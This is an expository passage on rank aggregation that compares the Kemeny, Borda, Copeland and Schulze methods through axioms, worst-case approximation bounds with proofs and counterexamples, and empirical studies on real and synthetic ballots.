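Borda can contradict the majority order, but Saari and Merlin state that it always places Kemeny's first alternative above Kemeny's last, so it cannot completely reverse a Kemeny ranking. Moving the first alternative of a Kemeny ranking to the bottom cannot reduce the ranking's total disagreement with the voters, so that alternative's margins over all the others must add up to at least zero. Its Borda score is therefore at least average. By the same argument, applied to moving the last alternative to the top, the last alternative's Borda score is at most average. If the Kemeny ranking is unique, either move increases the disagreement, so the first alternative scores strictly higher than the last. If there are several Kemeny rankings, the two can tie, as they do in a balanced three-way cycle. In the 45-voter example, the average Borda score is 90. E,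 which Kemeny ranks first, scores 102, and C, which it ranks last, scores 89.

Saari and Merlin also state the converse, mentioned above in the discussion of Borda, that every Kemeny ranking places the Borda winner above the Borda loser. This holds for three alternatives, the case that they work out geometrically, but it is false in general. Nine voters and six alternatives are enough to refute it:

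- four voters: D, E, F, A, B, C
- four voters: B, A, C, D, F, E
- one voter: A, B, C, D, E, F

The single voter breaks every 4–4 split, and the other pairs are unanimous. The majorities therefore have no ties and no cycle, and the only Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, D, E, F. The Borda scores are 30 for D, 29 for A, 28 for B, 17 for E, 16 for F and 15 for C. D is the Borda winner and C the Borda loser, yet the Kemeny ranking places C above D. C beats D, E and F by 5 to 4 and loses unanimously to A and B, while D loses by 4 to 5 to A, B and C and beats E and F unanimously. Borda adds up these margins, but the majority order depends only on which candidate wins each pair.

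The guarantee therefore holds in only one direction, but other scoring rules offer no such guarantee. Saari and Merlin report that every scoring rule not equivalent to Borda can produce any ranking, whatever the Kemeny ranking is.

### The axioms compared

The table is for complete ballots, with half a point for a tied contest under Copeland. "Yes" means the method satisfies the axiom on every profile. Copeland's method fails local independence in the 45-voter example, where removing D, which it ranks last, moves C from a tie with A and B to a tie with E for first place.

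| Axiom | Kemeny | Borda | Copeland | Schulze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner always comes first | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A Condorcet loser never comes first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extended Condorcet criterion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Young and Levenglick's Condorcet condition | Yes | No | No | No |
| A majority above $1-1/m$ of the voters settles a pair | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
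| Reinforcement for complete rankings | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Young's consistency for winners | No | Yes | No | No |
| Participation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reversal symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of clones | No | No | No | Yes |
| Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives | No | No | No | No |
| Local independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | No | No |
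| Contests between other alternatives do not affect a pair's order | No | Yes | Yes | No |

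## Worst-case bounds on the distance from the Kemeny optimum

An approximation ratio limits how far a method's ranking can be from the Kemeny optimum, whereas the axioms show only where the two can differ. On every profile, a method with a ratio of 4 produces a ranking whose Kemeny score is at most four times the lowest possible score. Copeland has a proven bound of 4 and Borda has one of 5, but no constant bound holds for Schulze.

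### What a ratio guarantees

An approximation ratio bounds only a ranking's score, so a ranking that scores very close to the optimum can still have the wrong winner. The ratio also describes the worst profile, which may be very different from the profiles that occur in practice.

On a contested profile, a bound of 4 or 5 may not exclude any ranking. In the 45-voter example, even the worst ranking scores only 1.37 times the Kemeny score. A ranking and its reverse together collect $nm(m-1)/2$ disagreements, so a bound of 4 excludes some ranking only if the Kemeny score is below a fifth of that total. Voters must then agree with the Kemeny ranking on more than 80% of pairs on average. A bound of 5 requires more than 83% agreement, compared with 58% in the example.

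### Spearman's footrule

The proofs for Copeland and Borda both use a second distance between rankings, Spearman's footrule, which adds up the number of places that each alternative moves. If $r(a)$ is the position of $a$ in ranking $r$, the footrule distance between $r$ and $s$ is

$$F(r,s)=\sum_a |r(a)-s(a)|.$$

Between the Kemeny ranking E, B, A, D, C and the Schulze ranking E, A, C, B, D, B and C move two places each and A and D one each, so the footrule distance is 6. The Kendall tau distance is 3. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the footrule distance is always between one and two times the Kendall tau distance $K$:

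$$K(r,s)\leq F(r,s)\leq 2K(r,s).$$

Swapping two neighbouring alternatives moves each by one place, so $K$ swaps produce a footrule distance of at most $2K$.

To prove the lower limit, we turn $r$ into $s$ by swapping alternatives that need not be neighbours. At each step, we swap the lowest-placed alternative that still has to move down with the nearest one below it that has to move up. Everything between them is already in place, so the swap brings both closer to their destinations without overshooting. If they are $d$ places apart, the swap reduces the footrule distance by $2d$ and reverses at most $2d-1$ pairs. Repeating this until the rankings match gives $K\leq F$.

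### Copeland's bound of 4

Phung and Hamel prove the bound of 4 in their 2026 paper on constrained Kemeny rankings. This is the argument without constraints. An alternative's position is the number of alternatives ranked above it, so positions start at 0. Let $p_i(a)$ be the position of $a$ on voter $i$'s ballot, $c(a)$ its position in the Copeland ranking, and $t(a)$, its target, the number of contests it fails to win. Sorting by most wins is the same as sorting by smallest target.

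1. By the footrule inequality, the Copeland ranking's Kemeny score is at most its total footrule distance to the ballots, $\sum_i\sum_a|c(a)-p_i(a)|$.
2. Going from $c(a)$ to $p_i(a)$ by way of $t(a)$ cannot be shorter than going directly. The total is therefore at most $\sum_i\sum_a|c(a)-t(a)|+\sum_i\sum_a|t(a)-p_i(a)|$.
3. No ranking is closer to the targets than the one that sorts by them, because swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order never increases the distance. In particular, no ballot is closer than the Copeland ranking. The first sum is therefore at most as large as the second, and the score is at most $2\sum_i\sum_a|t(a)-p_i(a)|$.
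4. The difference between $t(a)$ and $p_i(a)$ is at most the number of opponents $b$ for which voter $i$ disagrees with the majority about $a$ and $b$. Summing over alternatives counts each such pair twice, so the score is at most four times the number of minority votes.

The majority results need not form a ranking, but on each pair they disagree with as few voters as possible. No ranking, including the Kemeny ranking, can do better, so the number of minority votes is at most the Kemeny score. This completes the proof, which also works if some pairs tie, whether a tie is worth 0, ½ or 1.

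The table follows the proof through the 45-voter example, using the Copeland ranking E, A, C, B, D, with ties broken by smallest loss.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Kemeny score of the Copeland ranking | 193 |
| Its total footrule distance to the ballots | 334 |
| The same distance by way of the targets | 458 |
| Twice the ballots' distance from the targets | 556 |
| Four times the minority votes | 696 |
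| Four times the lowest Kemeny score | 760 |

Each step of the proof uses a worst-case estimate, so a profile would have to be the worst case for every step to reach a ratio of 4.

Phung and Hamel's theorem also covers a more general problem, in which an organiser fixes the order of some pairs in advance. Their version of Copeland counts each fixed pair as a win for the alternative that must come first. The resulting ranking may violate some of the fixed pairs, but its score is at most four times that of the best ranking that respects them all. Two slower methods in the paper, which first solve a linear program, always respect the fixed pairs and have bounds of 4 and 8.

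For general weighted tournaments, the bound rises to 9. A weighted tournament gives each pair of candidates two weights that add up to 1, like the shares of voters who prefer each one, but the weights need not come from actual ballots. Without ballots, the proof has to compare the Copeland ranking with the optimal one directly, which gives a looser bound.

### Borda's bound of 5

Sorting by Borda score is the same as sorting by average position on the ballots, so Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra (2010) use average positions as the targets in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*. Let $s$ be the Kemeny ranking's score divided by the number of voters.

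The Borda ranking's Kemeny score is at most five times the optimum. Let $s$ be the average number of pairs on which a voter disagrees with the Kemeny ranking. An alternative's position in that ranking differs from its average position across voters by at most the average number of disagreements about pairs that include it. Each pair includes two alternatives, so these differences sum to at most $2s$. The Borda ranking sorts alternatives by average position, which minimizes this sum, so its differences also sum to at most $2s$. The footrule distance between the two rankings is therefore at most $4s$, and so is their Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs they order differently. Reversing one pair changes the average number of disagreements by at most 1, so the average for the Borda ranking is at most $s+4s=5s$.

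The argument doesn't use the ballots, so the bound of 5 holds for every weighted tournament. The same argument gives Phung and Hamel's bound of 9 for Copeland. Replacing each weight by 0 or 1 adds at most another $2s$ to the distance from the targets, so the final sum is $s+8s=9s$.

### Are the bounds tight?

For weighted tournaments, 5 is the best possible bound for Borda. Coppersmith and colleagues construct tournaments from long blocks of players in which each player beats everyone later in the same block. A few upsets between neighbouring blocks leave the earlier players in a block with slightly fewer wins than the later ones, so sorting by wins reverses nearly the whole block. As the blocks grow, the number of contradicted results approaches five times the minimum. All the weights are 0 or 1, so Copeland and Borda give the same ranking here, and Copeland's best bound for weighted tournaments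 lies between 5 and 9.

These examples do not show how bad Borda can be on an actual profile of votes, because a weight of 1 corresponds to a unanimous majority, and unanimous majorities cannot form a cycle. Coppersmith and colleagues therefore left that question open.

The Borda ranking can have more than twice the minimum Kemeny score. Suppose that 99 of 100 voters cast the same ballot, with 99 alternatives at the top, then A, B, C, then another 99 at the bottom. The last voter moves C to the top and A to the bottom. The Kemeny ranking is the ballot that 99 voters cast, with a score of 201. Borda instead puts C above B and B above A, because the 100-place gaps between them on the last ballot outweigh the one-place gaps on the other 99. Its ranking scores 495, which is 2.46 times the minimum. Similar profiles with more alternatives in the middle group bring the ratio close to 3, so Borda's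 worst case on profiles lies between 3 and 5.

The bound for Copeland is older than its date in Phung and Hamel's paper suggests. In *Rank Aggregation*, Freund and Williamson (2015) credited the bound of 4 to an unpublished manuscript by Ronald Fagin and four colleagues, and proved a weaker bound of 11 themselves so that the literature would contain at least one proof. The manuscript appeared in a journal in October 2016 as *An Algorithmic View of Voting* (Fagin, Kumar and colleagues, 2016).

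Freund and Williamson also proved that Copeland's worst-case ratio on profiles is at least 2. In their example, one voter ranks X, Z, Y, $k$ voters rank Y, X, Z and $k$ rank Z, Y, X. Y beats X by $2k$ to 1, while X beats Z and Z beats Y by a single vote each, so all three alternatives tie under Copeland. The optimal Kemeny score is $2k+2$, but a tie-break that produces X, Y, Z gives a score of $4k+1$, so the ratio approaches 2 as $k$ grows. A tie-break that uses the size of the majorities avoids this, but one that uses only who beat whom cannot, because it treats the nearly unanimous majority the same as the two narrow ones. Copeland's worst-case ratio on profiles therefore lies between 2 and 4.

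### Schulze has no constant bound

Schulze appears to have no published approximation ratio, and a fairly simple profile rules out any constant ratio. The profile has nine alternatives arranged in a circle in the order A, B, then $p_1$ to $p_7$. Each of ten voters starts at one alternative and ranks the others in order around the circle. Two voters start at B, and one starts at each of the other alternatives.

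A beats B by 8 to 2, and each of the remaining alternatives beats the next one on the circle by 9 to 1. The path from B through $p_1,\dots,p_7$ to A therefore has strength 9, while no path from A to B is stronger than 8. The Schulze ranking starts with B and ends with A, although eight of the ten voters prefer A to B.

Replacing A with 100 clones and B with another 100 still leaves every copy of B above every copy of A, because Schulze is independent of clones. The resulting ranking contradicts 10,000 pairwise majorities of 8 to 2. Its Kemeny score is 85,656, compared with 27,056 for the ranking that lists the copies of A first, then the copies of B, then $p_1$ to $p_7$. With $n$ voters and enough clones, the ratio of the Schulze score to the optimal score approaches at least $(n-2)/2$, so it grows without limit as voters are added. The ratio cannot exceed $n-1$, because Schulze never reverses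 a unanimous preference.

*An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality* (2019) gives a worst-case result for Schulze. It treats voters and candidates as points in space and compares the winner's total distance from the voters with that of the best candidate. For a large number of candidates $m$, the worst ratio is between about $0.7\sqrt m$ and $2.8\sqrt m$. This result covers only the winner and does not bound the Kemeny score.

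### Better bounds and worse rankings

Some simple methods have better bounds than Borda or Copeland. Footrule aggregation, which Dwork and colleagues proposed for web search, returns the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance to the ballots. The distance added by putting an alternative in a given place does not depend on where the others go, so finding this ranking is an assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve in about $m^3$ steps. *How to aggregate Top-lists* (Mathieu and Mauras, 2018) gives the short proof that the ranking's ratio is at most 2. The ranking's Kemeny score is at most its total footrule distance. That distance is at most the Kemeny ranking's total footrule distance, which is at most twice the Kemeny ranking's score.

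Picking a ballot at random also has a ratio of at most 2 on average. Suppose $qn$ of the $n$ voters are in the minority on some pair. A random ballot sides with the majority with probability $1-q$ and disagrees with $qn$ voters, or sides with the minority with probability $q$ and disagrees with $(1-q)n$. The expected number of disagreements is $2q(1-q)n$, at most twice the $qn$ that any ranking must have on that pair. Some ballot must do at least as well as the average, so choosing the ballot with the lowest Kemeny score guarantees a ratio of at most 2. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) credits this result to Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman, while Mathieu and Mauras call the random version folklore.

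In 2007 Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy found the algorithm with the best guarantee, a polynomial-time approximation scheme that achieves a ratio of at most $1+\varepsilon$ for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. However, its running time is doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon$, and *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) describes the scheme as impractical.

The table compares the guarantees with the results in the 45-voter example, where the lowest score is 190.

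| Method | Proven ratio | Score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 5 | 206 | 8.4% |
| Copeland, ties by smallest loss | 4 | 193 | 1.6% |
| Schulze | none | 193 | 1.6% |
| Footrule aggregation | 2 | 198 | 4.2% |
| Random ballot | 2 on average | 209.3 on average | 10.2% |
| Best ballot | 2 | 190 | 0% |

Schulze has no worst-case guarantee, but its score here is lower than that of footrule aggregation. Footrule aggregation returns the ranking C, A, E, B, D, which places C first even though it is last in the Kemeny ranking.

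The best ballot is the Kemeny ranking here only by luck. Suppose instead that ten voters start from one common ranking of 20 alternatives and each swaps a different pair of neighbours, with no alternative in two swaps. Borda, Copeland and Schulze all recover the common ranking, which is the Kemeny ranking and has a score of 10. Every ballot scores 18, because it orders two pairs differently from each of the other nine. Choosing the best ballot therefore gives a score 80% above the optimum, even though this method has a bound of 2 and the other three have worse bounds or none.

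Experience with other methods also suggests that a worst-case bound is useful for ruling out very bad rankings but is a poor basis for choosing between methods. MC4, another method from Dwork and colleagues, simulates a random walk that picks an alternative at each step and moves there if a majority prefers it to the current one. It ranks alternatives by how often the walk visits them. Freund and Williamson describe its results in practice as extremely good, yet they proved that its worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to the number of alternatives. The random ballot has a bound of 2, but *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking* (Ali and Meila, 2011) included it in its comparison only as a "strawman". Boehmer and colleagues observe that algorithms designed for good ratios usually have few other advantages.

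### A check for any profile

A user can get a much better guarantee from the profile itself. Adding the smaller of the two counts for each pair of candidates in the pairwise matrix gives a lower bound on every ranking's Kemeny score. In the 45-voter example this bound is 174. The Copeland and Schulze rankings score 193, so they are at most 10.9% above the minimum (193/174 ≈ 1.109). The same check gives at most 18.4% for Borda. A user can run it without knowing the Kemeny ranking, and it takes about $m^2$ steps once the matrix is ready.

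The true gaps are 1.6% and 8.4%. The check overstates them because its lower bound counts only the minority votes on each pair, and no ranking can score that low when the majorities form a cycle. Even the Kemeny ranking, whose true gap is zero, appears to be up to 9.2% above the minimum. The lower bound is always at least half the Kemeny score, though, because a random ballot's expected score is at most twice the number of minority votes.

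Ali and Meila used the ratio between the Borda score and this lower bound to decide whether a slower algorithm was worth running. Across their data sets, the improvement from a more thorough search rose almost linearly with the ratio. They warn that the ratio can be high even when the ranking is already optimal. In a balanced three-way cycle with three voters, the lower bound is 3 and the Kemeny score is 4, so an optimal ranking's score appears to be up to 33% too high.

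Conitzer, Davenport and Kalagnanam (2006), in *Improved Bounds for Computing Kemeny Rankings*, obtained tighter lower bounds from majority cycles and linear programs. One can give each cycle a weight, as long as the cycles that use a given majority have a total weight no greater than its margin. Every ranking overrules a majority in each cycle, so the sum of the weights is a lower bound on the total margin that it overrules. Four cycles are enough for the 45-voter example:

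| Cycle | Weight |
|---|---|
| C beats B, B beats D, D beats C | 11 |
| C beats B, B beats A, A beats C | 2 |
| C beats E, E beats B, B beats A, A beats C | 2 |
| C beats E, E beats A, A beats C | 1 |

The weights add up to 16, so no ranking can score below 174 + 16 = 190. E, B, A, D, C scores exactly 190, which proves that it is a Kemeny ranking without the need to check the other 119. On larger profiles, even the best choice of weights can give a bound below the minimum score.

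These checks limit the score but don't identify which pairs are in the right order. Phung and Hamel give a test for single pairs. If $x$ beats $y$ by more than the sum of the margins by which other alternatives beat $x$, every Kemeny ranking puts $x$ above $y$. If a Kemeny ranking had $y$ above $x$, moving $x$ to just above $y$ would lower the score by the margin over $y$ and raise it by at most the sum, so the ranking could not have been optimal. The same holds for the sum of the margins by which $y$ beats other alternatives, since one could move $y$ to just below $x$ instead. The full test also combines the two sums, and repeats using the pairs already settled.

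In the 45-voter example, E beats B by 9 and loses only to C, by 3, so E is above B in every Kemeny ranking. A beats C by 7 and loses to B and E by a total of 6, so A is always above C. D beats only C, by 11, and loses to each of A, B and E by more than 11, so all three are always above D. The test settles five of the ten pairs in a profile where the Condorcet partition settled none. The Borda and Schulze rankings agree with all five. The footrule ranking puts C above A, so a user can tell without computing a Kemeny ranking that it is not one.

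## Measured agreement on real rankings

Worst-case bounds don't show how close the fast methods usually come to the Kemeny ranking. A few researchers have tested this by running fast methods and an exact solver on the same ballots, but they measured agreement in different ways and mostly left out Schulze.

### Four measures of agreement

The strictest measure is whether a method returns exactly the Kemeny ranking. The Kendall tau distance between the two rankings and the score gap are less strict. Many authors divide the distance by the number of pairs, $m(m-1)/2$, so that it runs from 0 to 1. A user who needs only a winner can check whether both rankings put the same candidate first.

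In the 45-voter example, the Kemeny ranking is E, B, A, D, C. All of the fast methods put E first, but none returns the full Kemeny ranking. Copeland ties A, B and C, so the table includes three of the six ways to order them.

| Method | Ranking | Pairs that differ, out of 10 | Score | Score gap | Same first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | E, A, B, C, D | 2 | 206 | 8.4% | Yes |
| Schulze | E, A, C, B, D | 3 | 193 | 1.6% | Yes |
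| Copeland, tie-break with the lowest score | E, A, C, B, D | 3 | 193 | 1.6% | Yes |
| Copeland, tie-break nearest to Kemeny | E, B, A, C, D | 1 | 201 | 5.8% | Yes |
| Copeland, tie-break with the highest score | E, B, C, A, D | 2 | 208 | 9.5% | Yes |

Borda's ranking differs from the Kemeny ranking on two pairs and Schulze's differs on three, but Schulze's score is closer to the minimum. Both methods rank A above B and C above D, against majorities with margins of 5 and 11, which puts Borda's score 16 above the minimum. Schulze also ranks C above B. The Kemeny ranking puts B above C even though C beats B by 13, so this third difference lowers Schulze's score by 13 and leaves it 3 above the minimum.

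Among the Copeland tie-breaks, the order that differs from Kemeny on one pair also has a much larger gap than one that differs on three. If each tied pair counts as half a difference, Copeland's distance is 2.5, which is also the average over all six orders.

It helps to compare a score gap with the gap of a random ranking. A ranking drawn at random disagrees with half of all the voters' pairwise preferences on average. In the example, this gives a score of 225 and a gap of 18.4%, so Borda's gap is nearly half as large as that of a ranking that ignores the ballots. In general, if the Kemeny ranking disagrees with a share $c$ of the pairwise preferences, a random ranking has an average gap of

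$$\frac{\tfrac12-c}{c}.$$

This is 400% if $c$ is 10%, but only 11% if $c$ is 45%. When voters agree on very little, every method has a small gap.

### Several Kemeny rankings

Distance becomes ambiguous when a profile has more than one Kemeny ranking. In the three-voter profile at the start, for example, both (x, y, z, w) and (y, z, x, w) are Kemeny rankings. If a fast method returns one and an exact solver returns the other, the two rankings have different first places and differ on two of the six pairs, so the normalised distance is 0.33. The score gap is 0 whichever one the solver returns.

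One could instead measure the distance to the nearest Kemeny ranking, but this may require finding all of them, and there can be very many. If half the voters cast one ballot and half cast its reverse, every pair ties and all $m!$ rankings are Kemeny rankings. Ties in some pairs are common when the number of voters is small and even. For example, four voters who each order a pair at random split two against two in 6 of 16 cases.

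For this reason Ali and Meila reported scores rather than distances in their comparison, whose largest group of profiles had four voters each. They point out that a score still sets a minimum distance, because reversing one pair changes the score by at most $n$. A ranking whose score is $5n$ above the minimum must therefore differ from every Kemeny ranking on at least five pairs. A small gap in score does not usefully limit how far a ranking can be from a Kemeny ranking, as A, C, E, B, D showed in the 45-voter example.

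### 104 algorithms on 49 data sets

Ali and Meila tested 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms, including Borda and Copeland but not Schulze. They found the exact minimum for every data set by stating the Kemeny problem as an integer linear program, a standard formulation, and running it through a commercial solver.

| Source | Data sets | Voters | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches | 37 | 4 | 275 to 348 |
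| World Cup skiing | 1 | 16 | 59 |
| Mallows model | 8 | 100 or more | 10 or 50 |
| Plackett–Luce model | 2 | 100 | 10 or 50 |
| Uniformly random ballots | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The last three rows use synthetic data. In the Mallows model, voters report noisy copies of one true ranking, and the probability of a ballot at Kendall tau distance $d$ from it is proportional to $e^{-\theta d}$, so a larger $\theta$ means closer agreement. In the Plackett–Luce model, each alternative has a weight, and a voter fills the ranking from the top down, drawing each place from the remaining alternatives with probability proportional to their weights.

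Ali and Meila write in their general observations that Borda was never more than 2.5% above the minimum score, but in their conclusions they write that slower methods can improve the score by up to 10–12% on some problems. They do not reconcile the two figures. If the improvement is relative to Borda, as the context suggests, Borda must sometimes have been at least 10% above the minimum. Therefore, 2.5% is not a safe upper limit, even for their own data.

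Copeland always improved on Borda when neither was optimal, and Ali and Meila recommend it as the only reliable compromise between Borda and the much slower methods. It did particularly well with ten alternatives. On nearly random Mallows ballots ($\theta=0.001$), Copeland was optimal and Borda was not, while at $\theta=0.01$ both fell slightly short. Copeland was also optimal on the Plackett–Luce ballots, as were most algorithms. These profiles were synthetic, with 100 voters each, so they do not show that Copeland is usually optimal for ten real alternatives. Ali and Meila broke ties at random, and a tie-break that uses margins might have done better.

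The real data sets are also less varied than their number suggests, since 37 of the 38 are web searches. Much of the data in each search is artificial. Ali and Meila took the top 100 results from each of four search engines. The combined list for a query had about 315 pages on average, so each engine's ballot lacked about 215 pages, which Ali and Meila added at the bottom in random order. This random order determines 68% of the places on a typical ballot and the order of almost half the pairs. It weakens the agreement between ballots and adds many evenly split pairs.

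The skiing data contain the opposite distortion. They come from both runs of eight women's giant slalom races in the 2008–09 season. Ali and Meila placed skiers who missed a race below the others, in alphabetical order. Two skiers who both missed several races are therefore in the same order on all those ballots, which adds agreement unrelated to their performance.

### Strong, weak and no consensus

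The methods' success depended on how much the voters agreed as well as on the number of alternatives. Ali and Meila distinguish three situations.

With **strong consensus**, most ballots are close to one ranking, and many algorithms find the Kemeny ranking. Borda is the recommended method here because more elaborate methods are not worth the extra work. With **weak consensus**, voters agree on part of the order, often the top, but not on the rest. This group, which includes the web search and skiing rankings, is where a better algorithm can noticeably lower the score. With **no consensus**, the ballots are almost random or come from groups with opposed views. There are then many Kemeny rankings, and one extra ballot can change the result, but Borda's score is again close to the minimum.

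Consensus in this sense depends on both the number of voters and how similar their ballots are. The table gives the average share of pairs on which a Mallows ballot agrees with the true ranking, calculated from the model's formula.

| $\theta$ | 10 alternatives | 50 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.7% | 52.9% |
| 0.1 | 56.9% | 73.9% |

Ali and Meila count both profiles in the bottom row as strong consensus, even though a single ballot with ten alternatives is little better than a coin toss. With 100 voters, chance typically moves the share who prefer one alternative to another by about five percentage points. Larger differences produce clear majorities, while the tiny preferences in the top row are too small to distinguish from chance.

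The top row also shows why a small score gap can be a poor sign of agreement. With 50 alternatives and $\theta=0.001$, the true ranking scored about 6% worse than the best ranking any algorithm found. Ballots agree with the true ranking on only 50.3% of pairs, so a random ranking would have scored about as badly. In this setting, a gap of 2.5% would be well over a third of a random ranking's gap.

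On the Plackett–Luce ballots with 50 alternatives, Borda came within 0.3% of the minimum. This is an excellent result, because the weights imply that an average ballot disagrees with the true order on about 31% of pairs, so a random ranking would have had a gap of about 60%.

Ali and Meila's quick test for weak consensus is the ratio of Borda's score to the sum of the minority votes. The ratio was below 1.02 on every synthetic data set, higher for skiing and highest for web searches. However, it can be near 1 both when consensus is strong and when there is none. The share of pairwise preferences that the ranking contradicts can be used to tell these cases apart, because it is close to one half only when there is no consensus.

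*An Analysis of Rank Aggregation Algorithms* (Lv, 2014) covers a similar range in a small comparison of university rankings. It used lists of the same 40 universities from three sources: one organisation in five consecutive years, several organisations in the same year, and a random generator. The lists from one organisation were the most alike. For each source, Lv drew 6, 8, 10 or 12 universities at random, repeated this 20 times, and compared Borda and a heuristic with an exact algorithm. Borda had the highest (worst) average Kemeny score of the three, while the heuristic came very close to the minimum.

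The heuristic's lead over Borda is the informative result, because no method could have beaten the exact algorithm in this comparison. Lv charted the averages without giving the gaps as numbers, and did not test Copeland or Schulze. The 20 repeated draws reuse the same few lists, so they are not independent evidence.

### Improving a fast ranking

Schalekamp and van Zuylen (2009), in *Rank Aggregation: Together We're Strong*, had already compared many of these algorithms. They noted that positional methods such as Borda use the complete ballots, while sorting methods use only the majority for each pair. They found that combinations outperformed the individual methods and that MC4, the random-walk method, did better than Borda. Ali and Meila report that their own results for Borda, Copeland and local search agree with these earlier ones. The confirmation is only partly independent, because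 Ali and Meila deliberately copied the earlier study's 37 queries and its random filling of missing pages.

Local search was the strongest addition in both comparisons. It starts from any ranking, such as Borda's, and moves one alternative at a time to the place that gives the lowest Kemeny score, until no move lowers the score further. On the web searches, Ali and Meila's versions came within 0.05% of the minimum score on average.

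Lowering the score can still move a ranking away from Kemeny's order. In the 45-voter example, we start from the Borda ranking and take the alternatives in alphabetical order.

| Step | Ranking | Score | Pairs that differ from Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | E, A, B, C, D | 206 | 2 |
| Move A | E, B, A, C, D | 201 | 1 |
| Move B | E, A, C, B, D | 193 | 3 |
| C and D stay; move E | A, C, E, B, D | 191 | 5 |

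No single move improves the last ranking, so the search stops there. It cut the gap from 8.4% to 0.5%, but it replaced the correct winner with A and increased the number of differing pairs from two to five. If the search instead moves C right after it moves A, C goes to the bottom and the result is the Kemeny ranking.

Ali and Meila therefore suggest several runs from different starting points. On the web searches, a run reached the minimum about half the time, so they estimate a probability of about 1/32 that five runs would all miss it. This estimate assumes that the runs succeed or fail independently.

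### Ties and missing alternatives

Many real ballots contain ties or leave alternatives out, and then the Kemeny ranking depends on how one counts disagreements. In 2015, Bryan Brancotte and colleagues published a large comparison of methods for rankings with ties, along with an exact solver. In their version, the aggregate ranking may also contain ties, and a pair counts as a full disagreement if only one of the two rankings ties it. The best results in most cases came from BioConsert, a local search that starts from each ballot in turn and can move alternatives into and out of tied groups.

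This way of counting puts Borda, Copeland and Schulze at a disadvantage. Suppose six of nine judges tie a and b, two prefer a, and one prefers b. Ranking them as tied disagrees with three judges. All three methods put a first, because a beats b by 2 to 1, but that order disagrees with seven judges, so its score is 133% worse. If a judge's tie instead counts as half a disagreement with either order, a above b is the better of the two orders. Score gaps from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

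Missing alternatives cause a similar problem. Suppose two voters list only a, and a third ranks b above a. If an unlisted alternative counts as worse than every listed one, a beats b by 2 to 1. If a ballot counts only for pairs where the voter listed both alternatives, b beats a by 1 to 0. Filling in the missing alternatives at random, as in the web searches, gives another set of ballots when several are missing.

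Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, avoided both assumptions by deleting voters and alternatives until every remaining voter ranked every remaining alternative. Each preference in the resulting profile comes from a real ballot. However, this method tends to remove alternatives that many voters left out, and these may be the hardest to rank.

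### Exact Kemeny rankings on PrefLib

PrefLib, the public library of preference data, seems the natural place to measure agreement more broadly. When Boehmer and Schaar described it, PrefLib held 701 elections in 36 data sets, but only 165 of the elections had at least ten candidates and not too many ties. They collected another 7,582 elections from sports, music charts and other rankings. In more than a third of these, the ballots are one media outlet's weekly rankings of American college football teams over a season. Such ballots are likely to be very similar, so the average agreement over a collection depends heavily on which kinds of data it contains.

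The largest comparison with exact Kemeny rankings on PrefLib seems to be the one by Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*. They ran their own method on 12,680 profiles and computed a Kemeny ranking for the 865 with at most ten alternatives, about 7% of the total. Their method gives each alternative $a$ a rating $r_a$ and adjusts the ratings to reduce

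$$\sum_{a\neq b}\frac{N(a,b)}{1+e^{(r_a-r_b)/\tau}}.$$

Each voter who prefers $a$ to $b$ adds almost 0 to the sum if $a$'s rating is far above $b$'s, and almost 1 if it is far below. The sum is then close to the Kemeny score of the ranking by rating, but it changes smoothly with the ratings, so a computer can reduce it in small steps. The constant $\tau$ controls how smooth the sum is.

The last column converts the published distances into numbers of pairs.

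| Alternatives | Profiles | Average normalised distance to Kemeny | Average number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 126 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 135 | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 109 | 0.043 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 92 | 0.029 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 73 | 0.032 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 88 | 0.027 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.023 | 1.04 |

With ten alternatives, the ratings order about one of the 45 pairs differently from the Kemeny ranking on average. Two different rankings disagree on at least one pair, so for small profiles the averages also limit how often the rankings differ. At least 97% of the results must match the Kemeny ranking with four alternatives, and at least 76% with five. The real shares may be higher, because Lanctot and colleagues compared each result with only one Kemeny ranking, and some profiles may have had another that was closer to the result.

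These figures apply only to the new method. The only other method tested in this part of the paper minimised the same sum in a different way, and its distances were 0.009 with four alternatives and 0.039 with five. The comparison did not include Borda, Copeland or Schulze, so the results don't show their distances. Copeland and Schulze do have an advantage over the new method in that they always put a Condorcet winner first, as Kemeny does. The new method failed to do so in 3% of the ten-alternative profiles that had one.

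Lanctot and colleagues compared Copeland with their method on a much larger problem: 31,049 games of the board game Diplomacy, played online by 52,958 people. Each game ranks seven players, so it gives 21 pairwise comparisons. They built rankings from most of the games and measured the average distance from those rankings to the results of 3,000 other games, which is a Kemeny score on unseen ballots.

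| Method | Average pairs wrong per game, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 10.5 |
| Plurality | 8.57 |
| Copeland | 8.34 |
| Elo, a rating system from chess | 8.34 |
| New method, two versions | 8.10 and 8.05 |

Copeland was the best of the established voting methods tested, but its average score was 3.6% above that of the better version of the new method (lower is better). This difference probably overstates the new method's advantage a little, because the new method's figures are the lowest points of curves that later rose again on the same test games. No exact Kemeny ranking is available for so many players, so the gap between Copeland's score and the exact Kemeny score is unknown.

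### How often the rankings are identical

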